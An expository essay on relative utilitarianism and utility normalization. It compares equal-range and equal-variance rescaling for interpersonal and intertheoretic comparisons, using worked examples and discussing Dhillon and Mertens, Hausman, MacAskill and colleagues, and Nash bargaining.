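Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that weakened versions of Arrow's conditions lead only to this rule. Their main change is to replace binary independence, which had stopped society from taking account of how strongly people prefer one option to another, with a condition about redundant options. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and the same gamble on the other options. Suppose Ann gives a fourth garden plan a utility of 2 and Bob gives it 1.5. Both are indifferent between it and an even chance of x or y, so it is redundant. Plan z is not redundant, because Bob prefers it to every gamble on x and y.

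To state the conditions precisely, let a profile be a list of vNM preferences, one for each person, over gambles on a set of options A. A rule assigns a social vNM preference to every profile. Two of the conditions are easy to write down, and Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, words them in much this way:

- Anonymity: if people swap preferences with each other, the social preference stays the same.
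- Independence of redundant alternatives: let A′ be a part of A. If two profiles agree on every gamble over A′, and in both profiles every option outside A′ is as good for everyone as some gamble over A′, then society ranks the gambles over A′ the same way in both.

Dhillon and Mertens add a weak monotonicity condition, which makes society respond in the right direction to people's preferences, and a continuity condition.

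If the rule also respects unanimity, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the weights can depend on the whole profile. Independence of redundant alternatives then says that the weights depend only on which combinations of expected utilities are possible,

F = {(E[u₁], …, E[uₙ]) for every gamble on A}.

On a graph of Ann's utility against Bob's, F is the triangle with corners at x, y and z. The fourth plan lies on one of the triangle's edges. Moving that plan anywhere else in the triangle doesn't change F, so the weights can't change either.

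The continuity condition is hard to state because relative utilitarianism is not continuous in the obvious sense. Suppose Ann's rescaled utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and Bob's are 0, 0.5 − ε/2 and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1. However small a positive ε is, society prefers the middle option and is indifferent between the other two, but when ε is zero, it is indifferent between all three. A simple continuity axiom would therefore exclude relative utilitarianism, but without any continuity axiom, a person's weight could depend on how many others share their preferences.

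None of these axioms explicitly involves a comparison between people, yet the rule compares everyone's gains. Dhillon says that if the comparison has to be attributed to one axiom, it is anonymity, because anonymity prevents society from scaling different people's utilities differently.

### Later derivations

Dhillon's separate axiomatization, published in 1998, replaced continuity and monotonicity with a condition called Extended Pareto. Under this condition, if society is divided into any two groups and the combined preferences of each group favor one gamble over another, society must prefer that gamble too. According to Dhillon's first theorem, the condition implies that each person's weight depends only on that person's preferences. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, showed that the theorem is false as stated. They did not know whether it could be repaired,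 and Karni and Weymark still called the question open in 2024.

In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (2017), Börgers and Choo offer their own derivation, which starts from a planner's choices. Suppose a planner is indifferent between two gambles that matter only to Ann and Bob. For Ann, moving to the second gamble is as bad as losing 10 percentage points of the chance of her best option instead of her worst. For Bob, it is as good as gaining 5 points. This planner gives Bob's points twice the weight of Ann's. Three axioms force the rate to be one for one:

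- Separability: the rate between Ann and Bob depends only on their own preferences. This stops a planner from giving someone extra weight for having unusual tastes.
- Invariance: if everyone but Bob is indifferent between three options, and Bob's utility for the middle one changes but stays between the other two, the rate doesn't change.
- Anonymity: swapping people's preferences swaps the rates in the same way.

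Separability implies that each person's weight on the 0-to-1 scale depends only on their own preferences. Invariance implies that it doesn't depend on those either, because a chain of small changes, each to a redundant option, can turn any of Bob's possible preferences into any other. A planner therefore can't give Bob less weight for having bad taste. Anonymity then makes all the weights equal. The proof requires at least three people, more than six times as many options as people, and no two people with the same preferences. Börgers and Choo present this as a description of how a planner might choose, and say that whether the axioms are ethically attractive is irrelevant to their purpose.

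Karni and Weymark give an ethical argument for equal weights that doesn't compare different profiles. They keep Harsanyi's assumptions and define the strength of a preference as a difference in utility on the 0-to-1 scale. Their impartiality axiom says that if exactly two people disagree about two gambles, their preferences are equally strong, and everyone else is indifferent, then society must be indifferent. In the garden example, replacing x with an even chance of y or z lowers Ann's expected utility by 0.75 and raises Bob's by 0.75. Society must therefore be indifferent, which is possible only if Ann's and Bob's weights are equal. With more people, the same argument works for each pair, provided that for each person there are two gambles where that person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent.

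Almost everything here depends on the definition of strength. Karni and Weymark admit that preferences don't imply this definition and that their arguments for it are contentious. They adopt it as a value judgement, in the spirit of Robbins's remark that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical principle. If Ann could get far more out of life than Bob, the rule would ignore the difference by design.

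### When an extra option reverses the ranking

Suppose two people assign utility 1 to option a and 0 to option b, while a third person assigns 0 to a and 1 to b. Option a wins by 2 to 1. Now add option c, which the first two put at −9 and the third at 0.5.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, rescaled | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second person, rescaled | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Third person, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
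| **Total** | **2** | **2.8** | **0.5** |

Now b wins by 2.8 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b, and c comes last. Adding c widened the first two people's utility ranges from 1 unit to 10, so rescaling to 0–1 shrinks their gap between a and b to a tenth of its former size. Someone who wanted b to win could get this result just by putting c on the agenda.

All three people prefer b to c. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow pointed out in 1951 that dominated options like c can change the result. It describes a related index, FLAW, which sets each person's range using only the Pareto frontier, the options that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. That would exclude c. But suppose the third person's utility for c is 1.1, not 0.5. Then c is that person's favourite, so it is on the frontier, and the totals are 2 for a, about 2.71 for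 b and 1 for c. Including c still reverses the ranking of a and b, even though society would never choose c.

Karni and Weymark call such reversals "arguably an unsatisfactory feature" of the rule. Dhillon and Mertens defend the rule's dependence on other options, arguing at the start of their abstract that if comparisons between people have to rest on preferences, "the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives must be violated". If we know only that Ann prefers x to y and Bob prefers y to x, we don't know whose preference is stronger. The only further evidence in their preferences is how each ranks x and y against other things.

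Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls imposing Arrow's condition on ethical judgements an unfortunate idea. One of Pearce's examples, which Peitler and Schlag (2024) retell in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, has a similar structure to the case of a, b and c. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, and the fifth prefers y. Knowing only this, most people would choose x. But under x the four children get 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, and the fifth dies of an illness that y would cure.

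Peitler and Schlag add four unavailable options. In each, a different one of the four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. Suppose every child assigns 0 to dying, 0.999 to life with 1,000 toys and 1 to life with 1,001 toys, and that the fifth child also gets 1,000 toys under y. If we rescale using only x and y, x wins by 4 to 1, but if we include the extra options, y wins by 4.995 to 4. On this view, c likewise shows that the first two people hardly mind whether they get a or b, and the original 2-to-1 verdict was mistaken.

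I find it hard to see how a defender of preference-based comparisons could do without this reply.

 The reply only works, though, if the extra options belong on the scale, and people can disagree about which ones do.

### Which options set the ends of the scale?

Dhillon and Mertens assume a set of options wide enough to include each person's best and worst possible outcomes, so proposing a new option can't widen anyone's range. Peitler and Schlag derive this version and another that uses only the options on the current menu. They point out that Arrow made two separate demands. Society must ignore preferences about options outside the menu, and its ranking of two options must not depend on what else is on the menu. Relaxing the first demand leads to a scale that covers all possible options, and relaxing the second leads to one that covers only the menu.

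In both cases, the relaxed condition still applies to options that are "comparable" to the rest, meaning that each person is indifferent between the option and some gamble on the others. The gamble can differ from person to person, unlike with a redundant option. Adding a comparable option doesn't widen anyone's range of utilities. Option c matters because it widens the ranges of the first two people, who think it worse than any gamble on a and b. The derivations require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, but they also cover people with identical or exactly opposite preferences, whom Dhillon and Mertens exclude.

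Peitler and Schlag apply the wider scale to a firm that can charge students and adults different prices. Students pay $20 and adults pay $35 when the prices are separate, and everyone pays $30 when there is a single price. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people would have paid and what they do pay. The best possible price for consumers is the firm's cost, which is zero here.

| | Separate prices | Single price | Best possible |
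|---|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 | $40,000 |
| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 | $245,000 |
| Students, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Adults, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |

The single price gives the larger total surplus, $82,500 against $71,250. On the 0-to-1 scale, separate prices give the larger total if there are as many students as adults, but the single price does if students make up less than about 29% of the customers.

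Many preferences lack the natural limits that prices have. Suppose Eve and Finn have the same preferences, except that Finn also cares intensely about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd. Both gain 1 from an ice cream, and Finn gains another 99 if the number is odd. If these are the only things at stake, Eve's range is 1 and Finn's is 100, so after rescaling an ice cream is worth 1 to Eve and 0.01 to Finn. Nobody can change the number of stars, so the two behave alike in every practical choice, yet the rule gives Eve's wish for an ice cream 100 times the weight of Finn's.

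Finn would give up an ice cream for an extra two percentage points on the chance of an odd number, and Eve wouldn't. A defender can reply that this difference is real, but it shows only that Finn cares a lot about stars, not that Finn cares less than Eve about ice cream. Using only the outcomes that a decision can affect would leave out the stars and restore equal weights, but it would also bring back the agenda problem, because a new proposal can change which outcomes those are. A fixed list of familiar outcomes would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose the list.

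The rule cannot be applied if a person's utility has no upper or lower limit. Suppose someone values every rescued kitten equally, however many there are. Every outcome has finite utility, but there is no maximum to put into the formula. If we cap the number at 1,000, each kitten is worth 0.001, and if we cap it at a million, each is worth 0.000001. The amount of matter in the universe could arguably set the cap, but then the weight of this person's wish to rescue one more kitten would depend on a cosmological estimate of that amount.

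### Is the rule arbitrary?

Sen's objection to Harsanyi, that using vNM utilities is arbitrary, applies to this sum too. Dhillon replies that the social ranking doesn't depend on using them, as long as we transform everyone's utilities in the same way. On this reply, the numbers only measure preferences, and relative utilitarianism doesn't include the claim that their sum is an amount of welfare.

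That doesn't explain why we should equalize the range. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, describes a common alternative in computer science, which makes each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose one voter gives x, y and z utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0, 1 and 1. Range normalization doesn't change these numbers, so all three options tie with a total of 1. Under the other rule, the second voter's utilities become 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so x wins. We could also equalize the variance.

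Aziz lists reasons for normalizing that don't favour one of these rules over another. Normalizing gives each voter an equal say, an idea that also led the philosopher Ted Lockhart to propose a range rule for moral theories. It prevents voters from gaining influence by multiplying all their reported utilities by a thousand, though other kinds of exaggeration still work. If Ann pretends that z is as bad for her as y, z's total falls from 1.5 to 1, level with her favourite, x.

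Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that the zero-one rule isn't arbitrary if welfare is preference satisfaction. On that view, people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it to be, whatever they feel about it. Suppose Ira and Jill are each at the very bottom of their own rankings. Then neither's preferences are satisfied at all, so they are equally badly off. Someone who says that Jill is worse off must be thinking of something else, such as how miserable she feels, which doesn't count toward welfare on this view. By the same reasoning, they are equally well off at the top of their rankings.

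Hausman supports this with a second argument. Suppose Jill's preferences change until they match Ira's, and she is at the bottom of her ranking both before and after. If the bottom of her old ranking was lower than the bottom of Ira's, the change would have made her better off. But her preferences are wholly unsatisfied both before and after, so the change hasn't made her better off.

Most supporters defend the rule by appealing to fairness, but neither argument does. Hausman relies on bounded vNM utilities to assign positions between the top and the bottom. With only a ranking, we could count the options above and below each position, but the count would depend on how finely we describe the options. Hausman's scale covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the feasible options.

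This has the strange result that people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, because their actual lives fall further short of the top of their scale, and people who are good at imagining misery count as better off. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla 2009) describes two people who each have their best option, one depressed and the other happy. Under the rule, they must count as equally well off. In an online discussion of Hausman's article, one participant objects that taking a bacterium from its worst state to its best would count as much as doing the same for a human. Another replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

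Hausman concludes that, because moral theories need comparisons between people, we should reject the preference-satisfaction view if it allows only comparisons as implausible as these. Weintraub (1996), in a critical note also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail. Weintraub adds that requiring a theory of welfare to allow ethically acceptable comparisons can undermine other plausible theories too.

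Relative utilitarians don't have to hold the view Hausman attacks. Karni and Weymark, for instance, use the 0-to-1 scale as a decision about how to treat people, and accept that it may not match how well off those people are. The depressed person and the happy one are then no counterexample, because nobody claims they are equally well off. But relative utilitarians who defend the zero-one rule this way give up Hausman's reason for thinking it is the only correct one, so the rule becomes one ethical proposal among several.

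## Is equal variance a fairer standard than equal range?

Equal range sets a person's unit using only two of their utilities, the highest and the lowest. Variance normalization uses all of them. The variance of a set of utilities is the average of their squared distances from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. To give everyone the same variance and add up the results, we take three steps:

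1. Subtract the person's mean utility from their utility for each option.
2. Divide each result by the person's standard deviation.
3. For each option, add up everyone's results.

The first two steps produce z-scores, which statisticians use to compare quantities with different units. Like utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, z-scores don't depend on which equivalent utility function we start from.

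Suppose Xia and Yusuf must choose between options a, b, c and d. Xia's mean utility is 0.5 and her utility for every option is 0.5 away from it, so her standard deviation is 0.5. Yusuf's mean is 3, and the squared distances of his utilities from it are 4, 49, 9 and 4, so his variance is 16.5 and his standard deviation is about 4.06.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia, original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
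| Yusuf, original | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Xia, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Yusuf, from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Total with equal range** | **1.1** | **1** | **1** | **0.1** |
| Xia, z-score | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Yusuf, z-score | −0.49 | 1.72 | −0.74 | −0.49 |
| **Total with equal variance** | **0.51** | **0.72** | **0.26** | **−1.49** |

We choose a under equal range and b under equal variance. Subtracting the means doesn't affect the choice, so we can just divide by the standard deviations, which gives totals of about 2.25 for a and 2.46 for b.

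Moving from a to b lowers Xia's utility by her whole range and raises Yusuf's by nine tenths of his, so equal range favours a. But Yusuf's standard deviation is only 41% of his range, because three of his options are close together. Xia's is 50% of hers, the highest possible, because all her options are at one end or the other. Switching to equal variance therefore raises Yusuf's weight relative to Xia's by 23%, which makes his gain larger than her loss.

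The two rules always agree when there are only two options, because the standard deviation is then half the range for everyone. With many options, they can differ widely. Suppose two people have the same range over 200 options. One puts 100 options at each end, and the other puts one at each end and 198 exactly in the middle. The first person's standard deviation is ten times the second's, so switching from equal range to equal variance multiplies the second person's relative weight by ten.

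### The case for equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend equal variance mainly as a way to combine moral theories, though they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. They assume that each theory assigns every option a choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing it, on an interval scale. Someone unsure which theory is right could multiply the choice-worthiness each theory assigns to an option by their credence (degree of confidence) in that theory and add up the results, but first they need a common unit.

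Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli both doubted that there was a good reason to equalize ranges rather than, say, the gap between the best option and the mean, or between the mean and the worst. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord answer with a principle of "equal say", under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions.

Their example of unequal influence involves two forms of utilitarianism, one based on total well-being and one based on average well-being. Suppose we match their units in a world with a single person, where the total and the average are the same. In a world of eight billion people, raising everyone's well-being by 1 then adds eight billion units of value on the total view and 1 on the average view. The total view would determine the answer to almost every question about population, even for someone who thought it much less likely to be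 true. If we matched the units in an enormous population instead, the average view would dominate.

The principle of equal say rules out Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives. Suppose one theory gives four options the values 1, 1, 1 and 0, and a second gives them 0, 0, 0 and 1. The second theory reverses the first, so the two should have equal influence. But the gap between the best option and the mean is 0.25 for the first theory and 0.75 for the second. Equalizing this gap would give the first theory three times the weight of the second, and equalizing the gap between the mean and the worst option would give the second three times the weight of the first. Leicht (2023) claims that theories have equal say under a different rule, which fixes the sum of a theory's choice-worthiness across options. If the worst option is at 0, this rule is equivalent to equalizing the gap between the mean and the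 worst option, so it has the same bias.

Equal range and equal variance both treat these two theories alike. The objection to equal range comes from comparing a "bipolar" theory, which puts nearly all options at one of two levels, with an "outlier" theory, which puts most options close together and a few very far away. In the paper's example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist view that forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value stops rising at ten billion happy lives and stops falling at ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

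Suppose that Sophie's family has four people and that each life saved counts as one happy life. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian range is 20 billion lives, and saving the family is worth one five-billionth of it. Under absolutism, the difference between lying and telling the truth is the whole range. If both theories have equal ranges over everything Sophie might ever do, she must tell the truth unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion.

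Equal variance rightly shrinks the bipolar theory relative to the outlier theory, but whether it does so enough depends on how rare the extreme options are. Suppose absolutism forbids half of all options. Its objection to a lie is then as small as possible, at two standard deviations, and a 1% credence in absolutism counts for 0.02 standard deviations against lying. Four lives outweigh that only if the utilitarian standard deviation is below about 200 lives. Even if every other option were worth exactly 0, the options at the two extremes could then make up no more than about four in every ten quadrillion. If they made up one in a million, the standard deviation would be ten million lives and Sophie would still have to tell the truth. The case is a strong objection to equal range, and equal variance avoids this objection only if catastrophes and utopias make up almost none of the options.

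### Distance from indifference

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give two formal arguments. The first starts from a theory that assigns the same utility to every option. Such a theory can never affect a decision, so they propose measuring any other theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory of this kind.

With two options, we can plot each theory as a point on a graph, with the choice-worthiness of one option on each axis. Theories that are indifferent between the options lie on the diagonal. A theory that gives the options −4 and 1 is about 3.54 from the diagonal, and one that gives them 4 and 1 is about 2.12 away. Rescaling each theory to the same distance from the diagonal gives them equal influence.

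For n options with values p₁ to pₙ, the squared distance to the indifferent theory that gives every option the value k is the sum of the squares (pᵢ − k)². This is smallest when k is the mean, m, so

distance = √((p₁ − m)² + … + (pₙ − m)²) = √n × standard deviation.

The paper equates the distance with the standard deviation, leaving out a factor of √n. Since √n is the same for every theory, equal distance still means equal variance.

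That conclusion depends on using straight-line distance. We could instead add up the absolute differences between pᵢ and k. The nearest indifferent theory then puts every option at the median, and equal distance means equal mean absolute deviation from the median. Or we could count only the largest difference. The nearest indifferent theory then puts every option halfway between the best and worst, at a distance of half the range, so equal distance means equal range.

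MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that straight-line distance is "not obviously correct" here. They point out that it is the only distance in the infinite family containing these three that treats every direction in the space alike. This is weak evidence about fairness, because all three distances treat the options alike, and it is unclear why fairness should also require treating alike the directions that mix several options.

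A theorem by Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, gives straight-line geometry a better motivation. They wanted a neutral way to measure how far apart two people's preferences are. Suppose Betty gradually persuades Alice, whose preferences move towards Betty's by the shortest path. It seems natural that if they agreed about a pair of gambles at the start, they should keep agreeing about it along the way. Distances should also stay the same if we relabel the options. With four or more options, only one smooth geometry meets both conditions, apart from its overall scale. It represents each person by utilities with a mean of 0 and squares that add up to 1, which are z-scores divided by √n, and measures the angle between them. The cosine of this angle is the correlation between the two people's utilities. Ann and Bob's correlation in the garden example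 was −0.5, so their preferences are 120 degrees apart. With three options, a geometry based on equal ranges also meets the conditions.

But Durand and colleagues warn against using these representatives to compare people. In one of their examples, moving from one candidate to another raises one voter's number by 0.71 and lowers another's by 0.35. They say these changes can't be compared, because the theorem concerns how much two sets of preferences differ, not how much either person has at stake. They also had to leave total indifference out of the space. We can keep halving the utilities that represent any preferences until they are as close to equal as we like, so the preferences have no definite distance from indifference.

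### Voting power

The second argument is based on voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election when all the ways other people might vote are equally likely. A theory's voting power is the chance that a tiny increase in its credence would change the decision, assuming we know nothing about how the rest of the credence is divided.

Suppose option A scores d higher than option B on some theory. A tiny extra credence p in that theory raises A's overall score relative to B's by about pd. This changes the decision only if B was ahead by less than pd, and the chance of that is proportional to pd. Doubling d therefore doubles the chance of changing the decision. So theories have equal voting power, on average, when they have the same mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between two options picked at random.

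MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrive at equal variance by also counting how much is at stake for each theory, since a utilitarian cares far more about winning a decision over a million deaths than one over a pinprick. The expected gain from the extra credence is the chance of changing the decision times the size of the improvement, so it is proportional to pd × d, or pd². The average of d² over two options picked at random is twice the variance, so equal expected gains require equal variance.

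"Equal gains" has no meaning across theories until they share a unit, and the argument for equal variance was supposed to supply that unit. The proposed solution is to use the same rescaled utilities both to make the decision and to measure the gains. Equal variance is then the only rule that gives every theory the same expected gain. Equal range fails this test even in its own units, because theories with the same range can have different variances. A defender of equal range would have to reject the test, for example by arguing that fairness depends on the most each theory could gain rather than on its average gain.

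The proof also assumes that each option is available independently of the others, but real options tend to come in groups. An opportunity to lie, for instance, nearly always comes with an opportunity to tell the truth.

Altogether, the two arguments lead to four rules, depending on the assumptions. Applied to Xia and Yusuf, they give these results:

| Rule equalizes | Assumption that leads to it | Xia's loss from a to b | Yusuf's gain from a to b | Choice |
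|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Distance is the largest difference | 1 | 0.9 | a |
| Variance | Straight-line distance, or voting power weighted by stakes | 2 | 2.22 | b |
| Mean deviation from the median | Distance is the sum of differences | 2 | 3.6 | b |
| Mean absolute difference | Unweighted voting power | 2 | 2.4 | b |

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer equal variance because it is the only rule that both arguments support, and because they find the assumptions leading to it the most natural. Dhillon and Mertens's axioms about redundant options support equal range. These axioms also reveal the main disagreement, which is whether the number of options in each part of a person's range should matter.

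### How much should each option count?

Suppose Xia and Yusuf discover two ways of carrying out option b, and neither cares which they use. If we count these as two options, Xia's utilities are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, and Yusuf's are 1, 10, 10, 0 and 1. Their standard deviations become about 0.49 and 4.59. Moving from a to b now lowers Xia's rescaled utility by 2.04 and raises Yusuf's by only 1.96, so splitting b, Yusuf's favourite, has changed the winner from b to a. Equal range isn't affected, because a copy of an existing option can't change anyone's highest or lowest utility.

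*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calls for a probability measure to solve this problem. The measure gives each option a share, and the shares add up to 1. These shares are the weights used to calculate the mean and variance. If each of the four original options has a share of ¼ and b splits into two versions with ⅛ each, the standard deviations stay the same and b still wins.

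With the measure, the method can also be used for some utilities without limits. If someone values every rescued kitten equally, their utility has no upper limit, so its range can't be equalized. But if the share of options that save exactly n kittens is ½ for one kitten, ¼ for two, ⅛ for three and so on, a utility of one per kitten has a variance of 2. If the shares shrink too slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/n³, the variance is infinite and the method fails.

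This solution moves the difficulty to choosing the measure. If the measure gives b a share m and divides the rest equally among the other three options, b wins when m is below about 35% and a wins when m is higher. The outcome can therefore depend on the measure, which neither person's preferences determine.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities they would assign to options before seeing any evidence. They reject current probabilities because these change with every new piece of information, and the comparison between theories would change with them. A person could then choose an option knowing that, once they had chosen it, they would wish they had chosen another.

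Comparisons between people face a further problem because their priors may differ. The paper argues that group decisions need a single set of probabilities anyway. When people disagree about probabilities, a group's preferences can't always be both coherent and faithful to unanimous preferences. But in an ordinary group decision, the shared probabilities describe how likely the consequences are, and evidence can correct them. When they are used as a measure over options, they also determine how much each person's wishes count, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that b deserves 30% and not 40%.

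### One decision at a time, or all together?

We can rescale utilities to equal variance within each decision, using only the options available at the time, or across all decisions. For the second method, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord average the variance over every set of options the decision-maker might face, weighting each set by its prior probability.

Rescaling within each decision can produce a cycle. Suppose someone has credence in three theories:

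| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, rescaling preserves only which option each theory prefers, so the option favored by theories with more total credence wins. B beats A by 70% to 30%, C beats B by 70% to 30%, and A beats C by 60% to 40%. Every rule in the family, including equal range, gives these results. When all three options are available, the weighted totals before subtracting the means are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so C wins, although it would lose to A if B were withdrawn.

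The 2020 paper treats such cycles as a reason to rescale across all decisions, though not a conclusive one. It gives more weight to a second reason, that some decisions matter more under one theory than under another. Whether to tell a small lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but rescaling within that decision would give both the same stakes.

The drawback of rescaling across all decisions is that nobody can do the calculation. Sophie would need to know roughly where lying to a murderer falls among all the options she could ever have. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not offering a procedure. *Moral Uncertainty*, which shares two of its authors with the paper, tentatively favours rescaling within each decision, partly because people can do it. It applies this method only to theories that can't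 really be compared, so rescaling can't misrepresent which theory has more at stake. It also doubts that cycles would let someone exploit the decision-maker.

Lockhart's original rule equalized ranges within each decision, which affects the Sophie example too. If Sophie can only lie or tell the truth, each theory's range is the gap between those two options, so she should follow the theory in which she has 99% credence and lie. The example therefore counts against equalizing ranges across all decisions, but not against Lockhart's rule applied to this decision.

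Equal variance within each decision does not always protect her either. Suppose she has a third option, which would condemn ten billion people to lives of agony, and that all three have equal shares. The utilitarian standard deviation is then about 4.7 billion lives, so her family's four lives are worth less than a billionth of a standard deviation. On the absolutist view, which forbids both the lie and the atrocity, the lie is about 2.1 standard deviations worse than the permitted option. That view therefore wins easily, even at 1% credence. Giving the atrocity a tiny share would avoid this, but then the result depends on the choice of measure. Gustafsson also argues, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that variance normalization can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory involved.

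### Can anyone be unfair to a theory?

Moral theories, unlike people, can't have a claim to fair treatment. If a theory implies that a decision matters little, perhaps we should accept that and let other theories outweigh it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss this objection and distinguish three things a normalization rule might do. It might describe how theories really compare, replace the real comparison when we make decisions, or provide a common scale where no real comparison exists.

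The objection is strongest against the first use. The three authors disagree about whether equal say is relevant to that use, but think it is clearly relevant to the other two. If no fact settles how two theories compare, we can't object that one of them really has more at stake, and we still need some way to decide. Even if there is such a fact, we might not want to follow it. Suppose someone is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and has the rest of their credence in a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views assign the same value to a life, the second determines almost every decision about lying, despite its tiny credence. Rescaling prevents this by departing from the natural comparison.

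Fairness clearly matters in comparisons between people, but it isn't clear that it requires equal variance. Hausman argues that going from having no preferences satisfied to having all of them satisfied must be the same gain for everyone. Under equal variance, going from worst to best is a gain of 2 for Xia and about 2.46 for Yusuf. The 2020 paper presents its other rules as a refutation of Hausman's claim that only the zero-one rule allows such comparisons. Those rules show that alternatives are possible, but not that the alternatives measure how far people's preferences are satisfied. Supporters of equal variance need to defend it as a fair way to share influence instead.

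Equal influence over a wide range of decisions can still leave someone with little influence over a particular one. Eve and Finn value an ice cream equally, but Finn cares 99 times as much about the number of stars being odd. If no option affects the stars, both have the same variance and their wishes for ice cream count equally. But suppose that 1% of the measure went to options that would make the number odd, with ice cream available in half of all cases either way. Finn's standard deviation would rise from 0.5 to about 9.9, and an ice cream would count about twenty times as much for Eve as for Finn, compared with 100 times under equal range. A defender of equal variance can reply that Finn gains influence over decisions that affect the stars, but if no such decision ever arises, Finn loses influence over ice cream and gets nothing in return.

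## Can preferences be combined without choosing a unit?

Equal range and equal variance both give each person a unit and then add up the results. If we multiply people's gains instead of adding them, the units stop mattering. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed this for two people who could both gain from a deal but want different ones. Their disagreement point is the utility each will have if they reach no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution considers only deals that leave neither person below that point, and picks the one with the highest product of gains:

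(Ann's utility − Ann's utility without a deal) × (Bob's utility − Bob's utility without a deal).

Suppose the shared garden will fill with weeds unless Ann and Bob agree on a plan, and weeds have a utility of 0 on both of their original scales.

| | x | y | z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds at 0 for both | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | z |
| All Bob's utilities tripled | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 2 × 9 = 18 | z |
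| 10 added to all Bob's utilities | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | z |
| Ann at 2 without a deal | 1 × 1 = 1 | Ann refuses | 0 × 3 = 0 | x |

Tripling Bob's utilities triples every product, so z still wins. Adding 10 to them changes nothing, because his utility for the weeds also rises to 10 and his gains stay the same. In the last row, Ann has been offered an allotment that is as good for her as z. Now x wins, although nobody's ranking of the three plans has changed. If they can also agree on gambles, they choose a 75% chance of x and a 25% chance of z, which gives gains of 0.75 and 1.5.

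So the method needs a baseline but not a unit. One reason to measure from a baseline, given in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018), is that people may have had very different levels of utility before they met, in which case their gains could be more informative than their levels.

### Nash's assumptions

Nash assumes that both people have vNM preferences, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. Four conditions then single out the product:

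- Efficiency: they don't settle on a deal if another would give both of them more.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the set of possible gains unchanged on some choice of units, they gain equal amounts in those units.
- Independence: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, they still choose it.
- Invariance: changing either person's zero or unit doesn't change the deal.

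The last condition is the relevant one here. Nash builds it into the set-up instead of listing it as an assumption. He sets the utility of "no cooperation" to zero for both people and calls their units arbitrary. Later accounts state the condition as an axiom. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) traces it to the view that "Sarah received more utility than Jordi did" has no meaning.

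The proof uses the freedom to choose units. When Ann has the allotment, dividing her gains by 0.75 and Bob's by 1.5 makes the deal with the highest product give each of them 1. On these scales x gives gains of 4/3 and 2/3, and z gives 0 and 2. Both pairs add up to 2. In any such problem, no deal can add up to more than 2 after this rescaling, because mixing a small chance of it with the deal at 1 and 1 would produce a product above 1.

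Now suppose Ann and Bob could choose any pair of gains in a large square that is symmetrical between them and has one side along the line where gains add up to 2. They would choose a gain of 1 each, by efficiency and symmetry. Their real options all lie inside the square and include that pair, so by independence they also choose it from the real options.

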